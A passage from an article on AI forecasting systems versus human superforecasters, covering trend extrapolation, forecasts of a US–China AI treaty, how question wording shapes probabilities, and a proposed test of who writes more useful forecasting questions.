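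Still, forecasters shouldn't always extend exponential trends, because the models that forecast epidemics and hyperinflation went wrong by doing so. Someone who expects every boom to end will do well on measles but badly on AI until AI progress slows. The difficult part is judging when a particular trend will break, and we can't yet tell from the record on AI whether people or AI systems are better at that.

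AI forecasters don't have an easy fix. Alexander asked the institute's experts about telling a system to assume that people who expect very fast progress are right. They said the system would just give higher numbers for everything to do with AI, without working out the implications. He also considered asking what effect a policy would have if superintelligence arrived by 2030, but AI may be bad at conditional questions like this.

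People can also use the poor record as an excuse to dismiss forecasts they dislike. FutureSearch's system gave a 1% chance, and Preseen's 2.2%, to a treaty between the US and China that would slow down AI and use cryptography to check what data centres were doing. Alexander, whose movement has put a lot of money and effort into such a treaty, decided that the question was probably outside what AI forecasters are good at, though he admits that rejecting the first forecast that really challenged him is "a bad look". His reason is that AI experts have beaten superforecasters at predicting the course of AI. But a treaty also depends on what two governments will agree to, and AI experts have no obvious advantage in predicting that.

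### Choosing and wording the question

The Millennium Prize forecast also depends heavily on what "solve" means. It could mean that a company announces a proof, that mathematicians accept it, or that the Clay Mathematics Institute awards the prize. The institute waits at least two years after publication, so under the last definition the right forecast for 2026 was close to 0%.

In another example from the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 21% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by 2050 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) existed. In a follow-up survey, superforecasters gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, defined as AI that could replace human labour cheaply or transform the world to a similar degree. The extra twenty years should have raised the probability. The stricter definition probably explains much of the drop, though the survey also had more respondents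 and gave them no incentive to be accurate.

Hatch calls getting the questions right "the part no leaderboard measures". He warns that a prediction market can resolve on a technicality unrelated to what people thought they were betting on. A shipping company might ask whether two countries will declare war within a year, and get an accurate forecast of 1%. But countries often fight without declaring war, so the forecast could have an excellent Brier score even if the company's ships were attacked.

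A clear question can still not be worth asking. If a company will launch a product regardless of the forecast, even a perfect sales forecast won't improve that decision. De Neufville suggests in Telling the Future that working out how to use forecasts may now be harder than making them accurate.

AI systems can already do some of this work. Mantic's co-founder Toby Shevlane says in Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* that the most advanced models can write their own questions about the future and answer them. Shevlane is talking about his own company's field, and software has made basic mistakes in writing questions, such as giving away the answer. Hatch's company is also building AI tools to generate questions, so he presumably thinks software can at least help.

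Hatch is right that leaderboards don't measure this skill, but that also means they provide no evidence that people are better at it. A test wouldn't be difficult to arrange. Superforecasters and AI systems could each write ten questions for the same minister or manager, who would choose the most useful ones without knowing who wrote them. A year later, researchers could check which answers had changed a decision.
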